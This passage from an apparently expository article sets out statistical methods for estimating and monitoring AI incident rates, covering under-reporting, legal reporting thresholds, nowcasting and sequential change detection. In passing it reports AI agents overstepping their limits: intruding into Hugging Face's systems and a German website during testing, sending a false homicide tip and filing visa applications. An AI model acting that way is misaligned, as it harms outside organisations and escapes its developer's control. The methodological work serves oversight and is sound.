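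About one in six of those patients had a recurrence, so a sample of 200 was enough. A random sample of 100,000 from the 472 million unflagged transcripts would include about one in 4,720 of them. Finding one new incident in that sample would raise the estimated total from four to more than 4,700, and finding none would leave the earlier limit of about 14,000 unchanged.

The design is more practical for a smaller set of transcripts. If auditors read a random tenth of the 141,006 July runs, each new incident they found would add ten to the estimated total, and finding none would rule out more than 28 missed incidents. Anthropic could narrow the audit by identifying the runs in which the misconfiguration had left internet access open. If those were a tenth of the total, auditors could read all 14,100 and would miss only those intrusions dependent on that fault that they failed to recognise.

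## Incidents that are withheld, excluded or reported late

A developer may find an incident but not report it, either because it prefers to keep the incident quiet or because the law does not require a report. It may also report the incident months later. Omissions and delays lower the published count, as undetected incidents do, but auditors cannot find them by reviewing transcripts.

### What the count cannot determine

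The identity for expected reports implies that a published count determines only the product λdr. Let c = d × r be the probability that an incident appears in a report. Every combination of λ and c with the same product gives the same Poisson distribution of counts, so the counts cannot identify λ and c separately, however many runs the developer adds.

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach to such problems called partial identification. The analyst makes only assumptions that are easy to defend, and reports every answer compatible with them. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest Manski's bounds as one way to test a risk model against AI incident databases. For an incident rate, the calculation takes two divisions:

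lower limit for λ = lower limit for the published rate / highest plausible c

upper limit for λ = upper limit for the published rate / lowest plausible c

The exact interval for the July count is 0.44 to 6.2 per 100,000 runs. If c could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, the interval for the true rate is 0.44 to 62. This wider interval contains λ whenever the first contains λc, so its coverage is still at least 95% if the assumed range for c is right. If c could be zero, the interval has no upper limit.

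Guido Imbens and Manski showed in 2004 that such an interval can be slightly narrower. When the range for c is wide, a true rate near one end of the interval is far from the other end, so the interval could realistically miss it on only one side. Each limit can therefore be set with the full 5% risk of error rather than half of it, which gives an interval of 0.58 to 55.

More data of the same kind would help less than evidence about c. With 30 incidents in 1.41 million runs, the interval for the published rate would narrow to 1.4–3.0, but the interval for the true rate would still be 1.4–30. If audits showed that Anthropic detects at least 80% of incidents and reports at least half of those, c would be at least 0.4, and the upper limit on the true rate from the July data alone would fall from 62 to about 16. If that evidence has its own 5% risk of error, the combined interval is guaranteed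 only 90% coverage.

### A prior for the missing factor

A Bayesian analyst would give c a prior distribution instead of a range. The table shows the results for the July count with four priors for c. In each case, the prior for the incident rate gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates.

| Prior for c | Median rate per 100,000 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Even from 0.8 to 1 | 2.1 | 0.49 to 5.8 |
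| Even from 0.1 to 1 | 3.7 | 0.70 to 21 |
| Even in the logarithm, from 0.1 to 1 | 5.7 | 0.90 to 30 |
| Even from 0.1 to 0.2 | 13 | 2.9 to 38 |

The median rises sixfold from the first row to the last, although the data are the same. With this prior for the rate, seeing the count does not change the analyst's beliefs about c, because for every value of c some incident rate fits the count equally well.

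The priors in the two middle rows are both meant to express ignorance about c over the same range. The first spreads its weight evenly over c. The second gives the range from 0.1 to 0.2 as much weight as the range from 0.5 to 1, which raises the median by more than half. Neither prior is more neutral. A prior is useful to someone who has evidence about a developer's searches and disclosure decisions. Without such evidence, the wider interval of 0.44 to 62 more fairly represents what the count supports.

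### How much goes unreported elsewhere

The only way to measure c directly is to compare reports with a more complete record. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, did this for companies listed on US stock exchanges. They matched 307 of the 1,389 incidents they took from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built largely from media coverage, to 21 companies. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the securities regulator from the 12 months after each incident.

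The filings described only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%, exact interval 0.4% to 3.3%) as specific events. For three more, they mentioned a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit. For another 278, they contained general language about AI risk, but that language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 cases.

To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents without a specific disclosure. They found nothing they had missed and put the upper limit on the miss rate at 7.2%. However, half of those 40 came from the 22 incidents for which they had found no related language. The other 20 came from the 278 incidents with general language, and finding no misses among them is compatible with nearly 40 missed disclosures in that group. The true share of incidents with a specific disclosure could therefore be well above 3.3%, though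 still low.

These percentages do not estimate c for an AI developer. Securities law requires companies to disclose information that matters to investors, so a company can legally leave out most incidents. The incidents were also already public, whereas c concerns incidents that outsiders may never hear of. Chincholikar and Chawla excluded private companies, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not search company websites. Their method would have counted what Anthropic disclosed in July as undisclosed.

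Medicine has studied under-reporting for much longer. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared doctors' voluntary reports of side effects with the numbers found by closer monitoring. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. If 94% of incidents were also missing from Anthropic's July rate, correcting for them would multiply the rate by about 17. The multiplier would be about 6 if 82% were missing and 50 if 98% were.

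That correction has no good justification either, because doctors and AI developers fail to report for different reasons. To report a side effect, a doctor has to suspect the drug, know about the reporting system and find time to use it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) notes that under-reporting is strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. At an AI developer, a few people with access to the logs decide what to publish. They are less likely to forget a confirmed intrusion than a busy doctor is to forget a patient's rash, but they have more to lose by reporting it.

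Reporting rates also vary widely between systems. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. In aviation, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's systems. Correcting for these rates would mean multiplying reported counts by anything from 1.1 to 25, so an analyst's choice of which correction to borrow would largely determine the estimated incident rate.

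In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in an actively monitored group. In a similar study of AI developers, an outside evaluator with full access to the logs could count incidents in a random sample of runs and compare that rate with the published one.

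### Incidents below the legal threshold

Some incidents never enter an official count because the law does not cover them. At a hearing of the California legislature on 10 August, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed afterwards did not meet it either.

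The definition explains why. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out, SB 53 covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to evade controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it

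The Hugging Face intrusion took place during a cybersecurity test and caused no reported injury. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that legislators weakened the bill's duty to report hacking so that it applies only when physical harm occurs.

The probability that the law brings an excluded incident into the official count is zero, so dividing by c cannot correct for the omission. The interval from 0.44 to 62 therefore covers only incidents that the developer would have counted if it had found and reported them. If California's first annual summary lists no critical safety incidents, intrusions like the one at Hugging Face may still be occurring. Qualifying incidents may also have gone unreported, since the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the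 law.

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the proposal would cover conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It would probably cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but not the false homicide tip or the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October.

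*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, goes further. It recommends that mandatory reports include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and trials of safe harbours that would protect companies that report early and candidly.

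Counting near misses would greatly increase the amount of data. Wei and Heim cite one estimate from medicine that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI had 300 near misses for each harmful incident, a year with three harmful incidents would have about 900 near misses. The standard error of the near-miss rate would be about 3% of the rate, compared with 58% for harmful incidents, so an analyst could detect a change in the near-miss rate much sooner. To estimate how often harm occurs, the analyst would still need the ratio of near misses to harm, and could estimate that ratio only from the few harmful incidents.

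The industry argues that a narrower reporting duty would produce better reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that broad definitions would make serious cases hard to find among many minor ones, and that companies would interpret vague definitions differently. The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary. From outside the industry, the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* welcomes the law's limited scope but warns that companies may come to treat the reports as a formality.

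Precisely worded definitions can leave loopholes, although the objection to vague ones is sound and vagueness can also help companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Under these laws, companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

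Voluntary sharing is a weak basis for estimating rates because participation can vary widely. The US aviation system for confidential reports, run by NASA, has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Reports from such a system can still reveal new hazards, but a rise in their number may only mean that more companies have joined. A mandatory count of precisely defined near misses, kept separate from the count of harmful incidents, would be best for estimating rates. The Forum's concern about volume is weaker if developers report near misses as periodic totals, along with the exposure, and write full reports only for serious cases.

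### Which incidents become visible

An incident is harder to withhold when someone outside the company knows about it. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. But Anthropic's July intrusions became public only because the company chose to look for them and publish.

Severe incidents are more likely to attract notice, so incomplete reporting distorts the severity distribution as well as the count. Suppose a developer has 90 mild incidents and 10 severe ones, and reports 10% of the mild and 80% of the severe. Its reports contain nine mild incidents and eight severe ones. The reported total is about a sixth of the true total, and 47% of the reported incidents are severe, compared with 10% of all incidents.

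The same selection can make a tail look heavier than it is. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, and the probability of reporting a loss is proportional to the loss raised to the power β, the reported losses follow a Pareto distribution with index α − β. If the reporting probability doubles with each tenfold increase in loss, β is about 0.3. An analyst would then estimate a true index of 1.2 as 0.9 and wrongly conclude that the mean loss is infinite. The reporting probability cannot exceed 1, so the distortion ends at the loss above which companies report everything. Fitting the tail only above that point avoids the problem but leaves fewer cases. If companies instead hide their worst incidents, the tail will look too light.

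Evidence on how strongly severity affects reporting is mixed. In five studies of general practice, Hazell and Shakir found that doctors left a median of 95% of all drug reactions unreported, but 80% of the more serious ones, so a serious reaction was about four times as likely to be reported as the average one. In hospital studies, the figure for serious reactions was still 95%. Chincholikar and Chawla found substantive disclosures for 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but their sample had only a 23% probability of detecting even a threefold difference.

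Public attention also affects when companies look for incidents. Anthropic began its July search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Meta disclosed similar cases within days. A cluster of reports from several companies may therefore reflect more searching, and an analyst should not treat those reports as independent evidence that models became more dangerous that month.

Another company's incident prompted Anthropic's search, so Anthropic's July rate avoids the upward bias that arises when a developer's own incident triggers the report. This advantage disappears if companies search after a rival's disclosure but publish only the results that suit them.

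### When diligence looks like danger

A developer that searches harder for incidents and reports more of them will look worse than a careless competitor. The two developers below are invented, and each has run a million tests. All rates are per 100,000 tests.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True incident rate | 2 | 6 |
| True value of c | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Incidents reported | 18 | 12 |
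| Published rate | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Lowest c consistent with its evidence | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Upper limit for the true rate | 3.6 | 21 |

Developer B is three times as dangerous, but its published rate is a third lower. If customers or regulators judge companies by published rates, the easiest way for a company to improve its rate is to stop looking for incidents. The threat of penalties also discourages reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends legal safe harbours because developers are reluctant to disclose information that increases their legal exposure. Wei and Heim attribute part of the success of NASA's aviation reporting system to NASA not regulating airlines and removing names from the reports.

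The last row of the table suggests a statistical remedy. A regulator could assume that c may be as low as 0.1 unless a developer proves otherwise, and compare developers by their upper limits for the true rate. Developer A has documented its searches and opened its disclosure decisions to auditors, so its upper limit is 3.6. Developer B has documented nothing, so its upper limit is 21. Developer B can lower that limit only by running more tests without incidents or by showing that it finds and reports most incidents.

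This remedy gives developers an incentive to manipulate the audit instead. A developer could plant cases that are easy to find, or show the auditors only a well-run part of the company. The default of 0.1 is a policy choice. It should be low enough that developers never benefit from hiding incidents, but incident counts can't determine how low that is.

### Correcting for late reports

Reports often arrive long after the incident. Anthropic's fourth intrusion happened in January and became public in September. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, but this was not public until Reuters reported it in September. Late reports also change the totals in incident catalogues. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the AI Incident Database continues to update its totals for past years. The most recent period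 therefore nearly always looks safer than it was.

Nowcasting corrects for this delay. The analyst uses older incidents to estimate the share of reports that arrive within a given time, and divides the recent counts by that share. Insurers use the same idea to estimate claims for accidents that nobody has reported yet. The table shows an invented record at the end of a year. Each row follows the incidents that occurred in one quarter and gives the total reported so far.

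| Quarter of incident | By end of same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 4 | 10 | 12 | | 12 |
| Third | 6 | 10 | | | 12 |
| Fourth | 5 | | | | 12 |

Reporting delay explains all of the apparent improvement in the latest quarterly totals of 12, 12, 10 and 5. The combined total for the first three quarters doubled from 15 to 30 in the quarter after the incidents. The combined total for the first two then grew from 20 to 24, a factor of 1.2, and the first quarter's total stopped growing after that. Applying the same growth to the later quarters gives 10 × 1.2 = 12 incidents for the third and 5 × 2 × 1.2 = 12 for the fourth, the same as in each of the first two.

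Of the 39 incidents reported so far, 20 (51%) were reported in the quarter in which they occurred. This overstates the true share because some incidents from recent quarters have not been reported yet. The factors above imply that the true share is 42%, or 1 / 2.4.

The estimate for the latest quarter is also very uncertain. The exact interval for a count of five is 1.6 to 11.7, which becomes 3.9 to 28 when multiplied by 2.4, and this doesn't allow for any error in the factors. Multiplying a count of zero changes nothing, so in that case it is better to reduce the exposure. Suppose a developer ran 100,000 tests last quarter and has reported no incidents. If 42% of reports would have arrived by now, the record is equivalent to about 42,000 fully reported tests, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.2 per 100,000 instead of 3.

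All this assumes that the delays stay the same, and in 2026 they did not. OpenAI's new disclosure procedure should shorten later delays. Anthropic's wider search went through old logs and could have produced many late reports at once. An analyst who applied the delays from before July to the autumn reports would probably scale up the autumn counts too much. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that short deadlines may produce premature and unreliable reports, though SB 53, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets developers amend a report when they learn more. Nowcasting should therefore use the date and content of each version. It cannot estimate incidents that a developer never reports, because they have no reporting delay to measure.

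### Waymo's crash comparisons

Developer reports can be used to estimate incident rates when the exposure is known, as it is for some driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, must report crashes to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and publishes the number of miles its cars drive without a human at the wheel. In 2024, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared the first 7.1 million of these miles with human driving in the same cities and found that Waymo's cars had roughly 80% fewer injury crashes per mile.

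In this comparison, human drivers' crashes go unreported more often than Waymo's. Waymo's cars record even minor contacts, whereas human drivers often settle a small crash without calling the police. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property. Waymo's researchers correct the human injury crash rate by dividing it by 0.68, the share of injury crashes reported to the police, which raises the rate by 47%.

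Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in police records and driverless cars have 0.8, which is 60% fewer. Correcting for unreported human crashes raises the human rate to 2.9 and the reduction to 73%. Because this correction can only raise the human rate, the uncorrected 60% is a lower bound on the reduction, provided that the developer's own count is complete. That bound doesn't depend on NHTSA's estimate of how many crashes go unreported. For property damage, the correction would multiply the human rate by 2.5, so the result depends much more on the accuracy of the estimate.

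Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers, and found that the driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. People have a financial reason to claim whether or not the other car had a driver, so under-reporting should affect the two groups more evenly. They may still be more willing to claim against a large company, which would make the driverless cars look worse than they are.

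In the invented example, Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the company reported about a quarter of its injury crashes or fewer. Underreporting on that scale would be hard to hide, because an injured person, another driver or an insurer usually has a separate record of the crash. An intrusion by an AI model, however, may leave no record that anyone thinks to check outside the developer's logs.

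## Telling whether the rate has changed

Comparing two periods avoids part of the under-reporting problem. If a developer finds and reports the same share of incidents in both periods, that share cancels out of the ratio of the two reported rates, so an analyst can estimate how much the true rate changed without knowing what it was in either period. But small counts vary a lot by chance, and developers seldom search and report in the same way for long.

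### Two periods

Suppose a developer reports 3 incidents in one year and 9 in the next, with the same number of runs in each. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) shows that the joint probability of two Poisson counts is the product of a Poisson probability for their total and a binomial probability for how the total is split. Only the split depends on the ratio of the two rates. The analyst can therefore take the total of 12 as given and look only at how the incidents divide between the years. If the exposures are T₁ and T₂ and the later rate is R times the earlier one, each incident falls in the later year with probability

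q = R × T₂ / (T₁ + R × T₂)

With equal exposures and an unchanged rate, q is one half, as in 12 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of nine or more heads is 299 / 4,096, or 7.3%. Doubling this to allow for a fall as well as a rise gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the apparent tripling could easily be chance.

The exact binomial interval for q, given 9 out of 12, runs from 43% to 95%. Solving the formula for R at each end gives an interval of 0.75 to 17 for the rate ratio, so the data are compatible with anything from a 25% fall in the rate to a seventeenfold rise.

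If one year has 3 incidents, the next would need at least 12 for the two-sided p-value to fall below 5%. If the expected count tripled from 3 to 9, the test would detect the change only about 31% of the time. Observed counts of 6 and 18, also a tripling, give a p-value of 0.02.

The table shows how the conclusion changes if exposure doubled between the two years, and if the reporting probability doubled as well.

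| Change between the years | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither doubled | 3 (0.75 to 17) | 0.15 |
| Exposure doubled | 1.5 (0.37 to 8.6) | 0.79 |
| Exposure and reporting probability doubled | 0.75 (0.19 to 4.3) | 0.88 |

Doubling the reporting probability alone would give the same figures as doubling exposure alone. A developer can publish its exposure, but somebody has to estimate the reporting probability. If exposure was constant and the analyst knows only that the reporting probability did not fall and at most doubled, the interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.37 to 17.

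### Watching for a rise against a known baseline

A regulator that reads reports as they arrive needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares a baseline rate with one specific higher rate, r times the baseline. If c incidents have occurred and the baseline rate would have produced μ by now, the test statistic is

r^c × e^(−(r − 1)μ)

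Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the same likelihood ratio as the bet behind the Poisson e-process, and adds a lower threshold at which the analyst stops and accepts the baseline. To keep the risk of a false alarm near 5% and the risk of missing an r-fold rise near 10%, the upper threshold is about 18 and the lower is about 0.105. If the rate has tripled (r = 3), the ratio typically reaches 18 by the time the baseline rate would have produced about 2.2 incidents.

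The choice of r matters a great deal. With r = 3, the statistic tends to fall whenever the true rate is less than 1.8 times the baseline, so a developer whose rate has risen by half will usually pass. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe a maximised version, MaxSPRT, which avoids this choice by using the value of r that fits the data best. Whenever c exceeds μ, the logarithm of the statistic is

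LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c / μ)

and otherwise it is zero. The analyst chooses in advance how long to watch, in terms of the number of incidents expected at the baseline rate, and computes a threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole period at 5%. For a period with 20 expected incidents, the threshold is 3.63.

The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which analyses health records every week, uses MaxSPRT to monitor new childhood vaccines. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applies it monthly. With a threshold of 3.63, a single event can raise an alarm if the baseline predicted fewer than about 0.01 events by then. Kulldorff and Silva show that waiting for at least three events allows a lower threshold of 3.29. If the rate has doubled, this raises the chance of detecting the change from 92% to 94% and slightly shortens the average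 delay. The table gives their results for the three-event version, with the delays converted into runs at Anthropic's July rate of one incident in 47,000.

| True rate, relative to baseline | Chance of an alarm | Average delay, in incidents expected at baseline | Average delay, in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 49% | 8.7 | 407,000 |
| 2 times | 94% | 6.6 | 311,000 |
| 3 times | nearly 100% | 2.5 | 119,000 |

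The averages cover only the cases in which an alarm occurs, and they assume that the rate was already high when monitoring began.

MaxSPRT also assumes the baseline is known. If the developer with 3 and then 9 incidents had a known baseline of 3 a year, the LLR at the end of the second year would be 3.9, enough for an alarm. The same counts were not unusual under the two-period test, because it allowed for the uncertainty in a baseline estimated from only three incidents. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) describes a conditional MaxSPRT that makes a similar allowance. Vaccine researchers prefer it when the historical group is less than five times as large as the group they plan to monitor, and AI developers will rarely have that much history for any model.

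Revisions to past counts can also invalidate an alarm. In Silva and Maro's example, all four adverse events in a study fall within the four weeks after vaccination and none in the following eight weeks. If the vaccine is harmless, the chance of this is 1.2%, so the researchers raise an alarm. They then learn that one event belonged to the later period. The chance of at least three early events is 11%, too high to justify the alarm. For Poisson counts, adding overlooked events at the next analysis does not increase the risk of a false alarm, but removing events that turn out not to be real does. Silva and Maro propose a stricter threshold that still controls the risk if up to a stated number of events later drop out. An analyst of AI incidents could use this threshold for automated flags that people have not yet confirmed.

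### A change at an unknown time

A long quiet period makes a test that started years ago slow to notice a new problem. E. S. Page's CUSUM chart, published in 1954, solves this by discarding evidence for the baseline. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as

Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

where Lₙ is the likelihood ratio for the latest month alone. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure replaces the maximum with a sum:

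Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

Both raise an alarm when M reaches a threshold b. If the rate never changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least b months. MaxSPRT instead limits the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period.

The Shiryaev–Roberts guarantee follows from the fair-game argument behind e-processes. Each month a gambler adds one dollar and bets everything at fair odds that the rate has risen. While the baseline holds, the gambler's expected wealth after n months is n dollars. At any stopping time, expected wealth likewise equals the expected number of months elapsed, so a gambler who stops on reaching b dollars waits at least b months on average. Shin and colleagues call any process whose expected value never exceeds the expected elapsed time an e-detector. The CUSUM statistic is also an e-detector because it equals the wealth from the most successful monthly dollar, which can't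 exceed the total.

Suppose a developer has a baseline rate of one incident a month. It records 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and 1 incidents over six months, and then the rate triples. For a bet that the rate has tripled, Lₙ = 3ᵏ × e⁻² in a month with k incidents.

| Month | Incidents | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts | MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
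| 9 | 4 | 49 | 98 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 178 | 363 | 2.0 |
| Alarm threshold | | 60 | 60 | 3.63 |

Shiryaev–Roberts raises an alarm in month 9 and CUSUM in month 10. MaxSPRT, which started in month 1, would reach its threshold in month 12 if three incidents a month continued. Wald's test would have accepted the baseline and stopped in month 2.

Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when both procedures use the same threshold, because it is never slower. An analyst who knows the baseline exactly can give CUSUM a lower threshold, and its worst-case average delay is then the shortest possible for the chosen time between false alarms. The delay for either method is roughly

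ln b / [r × ln r − (r − 1)]

in units of one expected baseline incident, if the true rate is r times the baseline and the bets assumed this r. With b = 60, that is about 3 months for a tripled rate and 11 for a doubled one. If the bets assume a tripled rate and it has only doubled, the delay is about 21 months. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the analyst can divide the money among several values of r.

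A rule can have a long average time to a false alarm and still have a high risk of an early one. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm in the first month half the time and otherwise waits 120 months averages more than 60 months. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an e-detector's chance of a false alarm within the first t months is at most t / b, or 20% in the first year when b is 60. Ramdas also shows that the same bound holds with exposure, such as the number of runs, in place of months. If b is 5 million runs, the chance of a false alarm is at most 4% over the first 200,000 runs and 40% over the first 2 million. Counting exposure seems better for AI developers, because their monthly volumes vary.

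E-detectors also work for data whose distribution is unknown, such as harm scores between 0 and 1. Shin and colleagues applied one to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80. With a threshold of 1,000 games, it detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. However, *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) points out that the analyst must specify the conditions before and after the change in advance, and the two must not overlap. For example, the incident rate could be at most 1 per 100,000 runs before the change and more than 1 per 100,000 after it. If the analyst can't specify a baseline, they can instead compute confidence sequences forwards from the start and backwards from the present, and raise an alarm when these no longer overlap.

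### After a new release

The incident rate may well change when a developer releases a new model, but the average over the developer's whole record is slow to show it. Suppose a developer has had 10 incidents in a million runs, or 1 per 100,000, and then releases a model with a rate of 3 per 100,000. After 100,000 runs of the new model, the all-time average is typically about 1.2. It typically takes a million runs of the new model for the average to reach 2, halfway to the new rate.

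The alternatives are to reset the count at each release, to use a moving window of recent runs, or to discount older runs gradually. The table shows each method's average estimate and its standard error. The window covers 300,000 runs. Discounting halves a run's weight every 104,000 runs, so the two methods are about equally precise when the rate is steady.

| Method | After 100,000 runs of the new model | After 300,000 runs |
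|---|---|---|
| All-time average | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1.5 ± 0.3 |
| Moving window | 1.7 ± 0.7 | 3.0 ± 1.0 |
| Discounting | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 2.7 ± 1.0 |
| Reset at release | 3.0 ± 1.7 | 3.0 ± 1.0 |

Resetting at a release gives an unbiased estimate immediately, but with only three incidents that estimate is barely informative. Resetting works only if the release caused the change. Anthropic's intrusions depended on a misconfigured test environment, and a fault like that can appear between releases and affect several models. A developer that resets should also divide the permitted error among its models, so that all their confidence sequences hold simultaneously.

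As Shin and colleagues note, the best window length depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows beforehand. A short window adapts quickly but contains few incidents, while a long one has the same weakness as the all-time average. Discounting has the same trade-off but avoids the sudden jumps that occur when an old incident leaves the window. For raising an alarm, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts don't require a window length, because they cover every possible starting month. For reporting a current rate, the safest choice is to reset the estimate at each release and show the all-time figure beside it. If the developer publishes its exposure for each model, a reader can also compare the new model with the old ones using the two-period test.

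### Who or what appears too often in the reports

Some changes affect only one group of users or one version of a product. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a sequential test for finding such groups when people submit their own reports. It requires the share p of each group in the population that uses the system. For each group, the test uses the betting method for bounded scores, with bets that the group's share of reports is more than β times p. Each report multiplies the bettor's wealth by

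1 + s × (x − βp)

where x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 otherwise, and s is the stake. With 29 groups and a permitted error of 10%, the test flags a group when its bettor reaches 29 / 0.1 = 290 dollars. The chance of ever flagging any group wrongly is then at most 10%.

The guarantee covers only over-representation among reports, so to draw conclusions about harm, Dai and colleagues assume that a group's ratio of reports to harmful events is at most b times the average. A group that is over-represented by a factor of β then has at least β / b times the average risk. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, its risk is at least 40% above average. If b could be as high as β, the test cannot establish that the group's risk is above average. The test also assumes that the reports are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, although Dai and colleagues explain that this can be relaxed.

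They applied the test to reports of myocarditis, a heart inflammation, after COVID-19 vaccination, using the US government's vaccine reporting system. With β = 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β = 3, it flagged the young men after 80 reports. Studies later confirmed that young men had the highest risk. The researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight, so the dates show how fast the test works once someone knows what to look for.

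Dai and colleagues' other dataset covered 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They simulated the reports for this dataset, so they could check the results against the true share of financially healthy applicants whom the lenders had refused. The table shows the average number of reports before the first alarm.

| Who was more likely to report a refusal | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Reports needed, β = 1.8 |
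|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 9,977 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 4,629 |

The test raised an alarm soonest when most reports came from people with poor finances, whose refusals did not count as the harm being tested for. It was also less accurate in that case. With β = 1.8, the groups it flagged had 1.76 times the average risk, compared with 1.98 times when financially healthy applicants reported most.

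A regulator could check whether each model version accounts for a larger share of reports than of use. This comparison is less sensitive to growth in total use or public attention, as long as users are equally likely to report problems with each version. But it needs dozens to thousands of reports, so it suits consumer complaints far better than a handful of intrusions.

### Trends from public catalogues

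Most AI systems have no regular developer reports, and two studies from 2026 try to infer trends for them from public sources. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of epidemic phases and place each type of incident in one of six: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. They first adjust the counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention as far as the data allow, then assign a phase using rules based on the level and recent trend of the adjusted counts.

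They tested the framework on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report every test collision within ten days and to state the miles driven. The researchers assigned phases to the same 85 months twice, once from media-based reports in the AI Incident Database and once from the state's records. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement, this is

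(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The monthly counts were barely correlated either (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. A change-detection algorithm found three abrupt changes in the database and five in the state's records, and only two coincided.

Some of the disagreement was inevitable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never occurred in the state's records. But the phases matched in only 13 of the other 39 months. The database contained between zero and four incidents a month, too few to show a trend reliably, and the state's records included minor collisions that no newspaper would cover.

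Abraham and colleagues also calculated database incidents per million miles. The raw count was flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, which they attribute to growing deployment. But the decline had a p-value of 0.27, so the rate may not have fallen.

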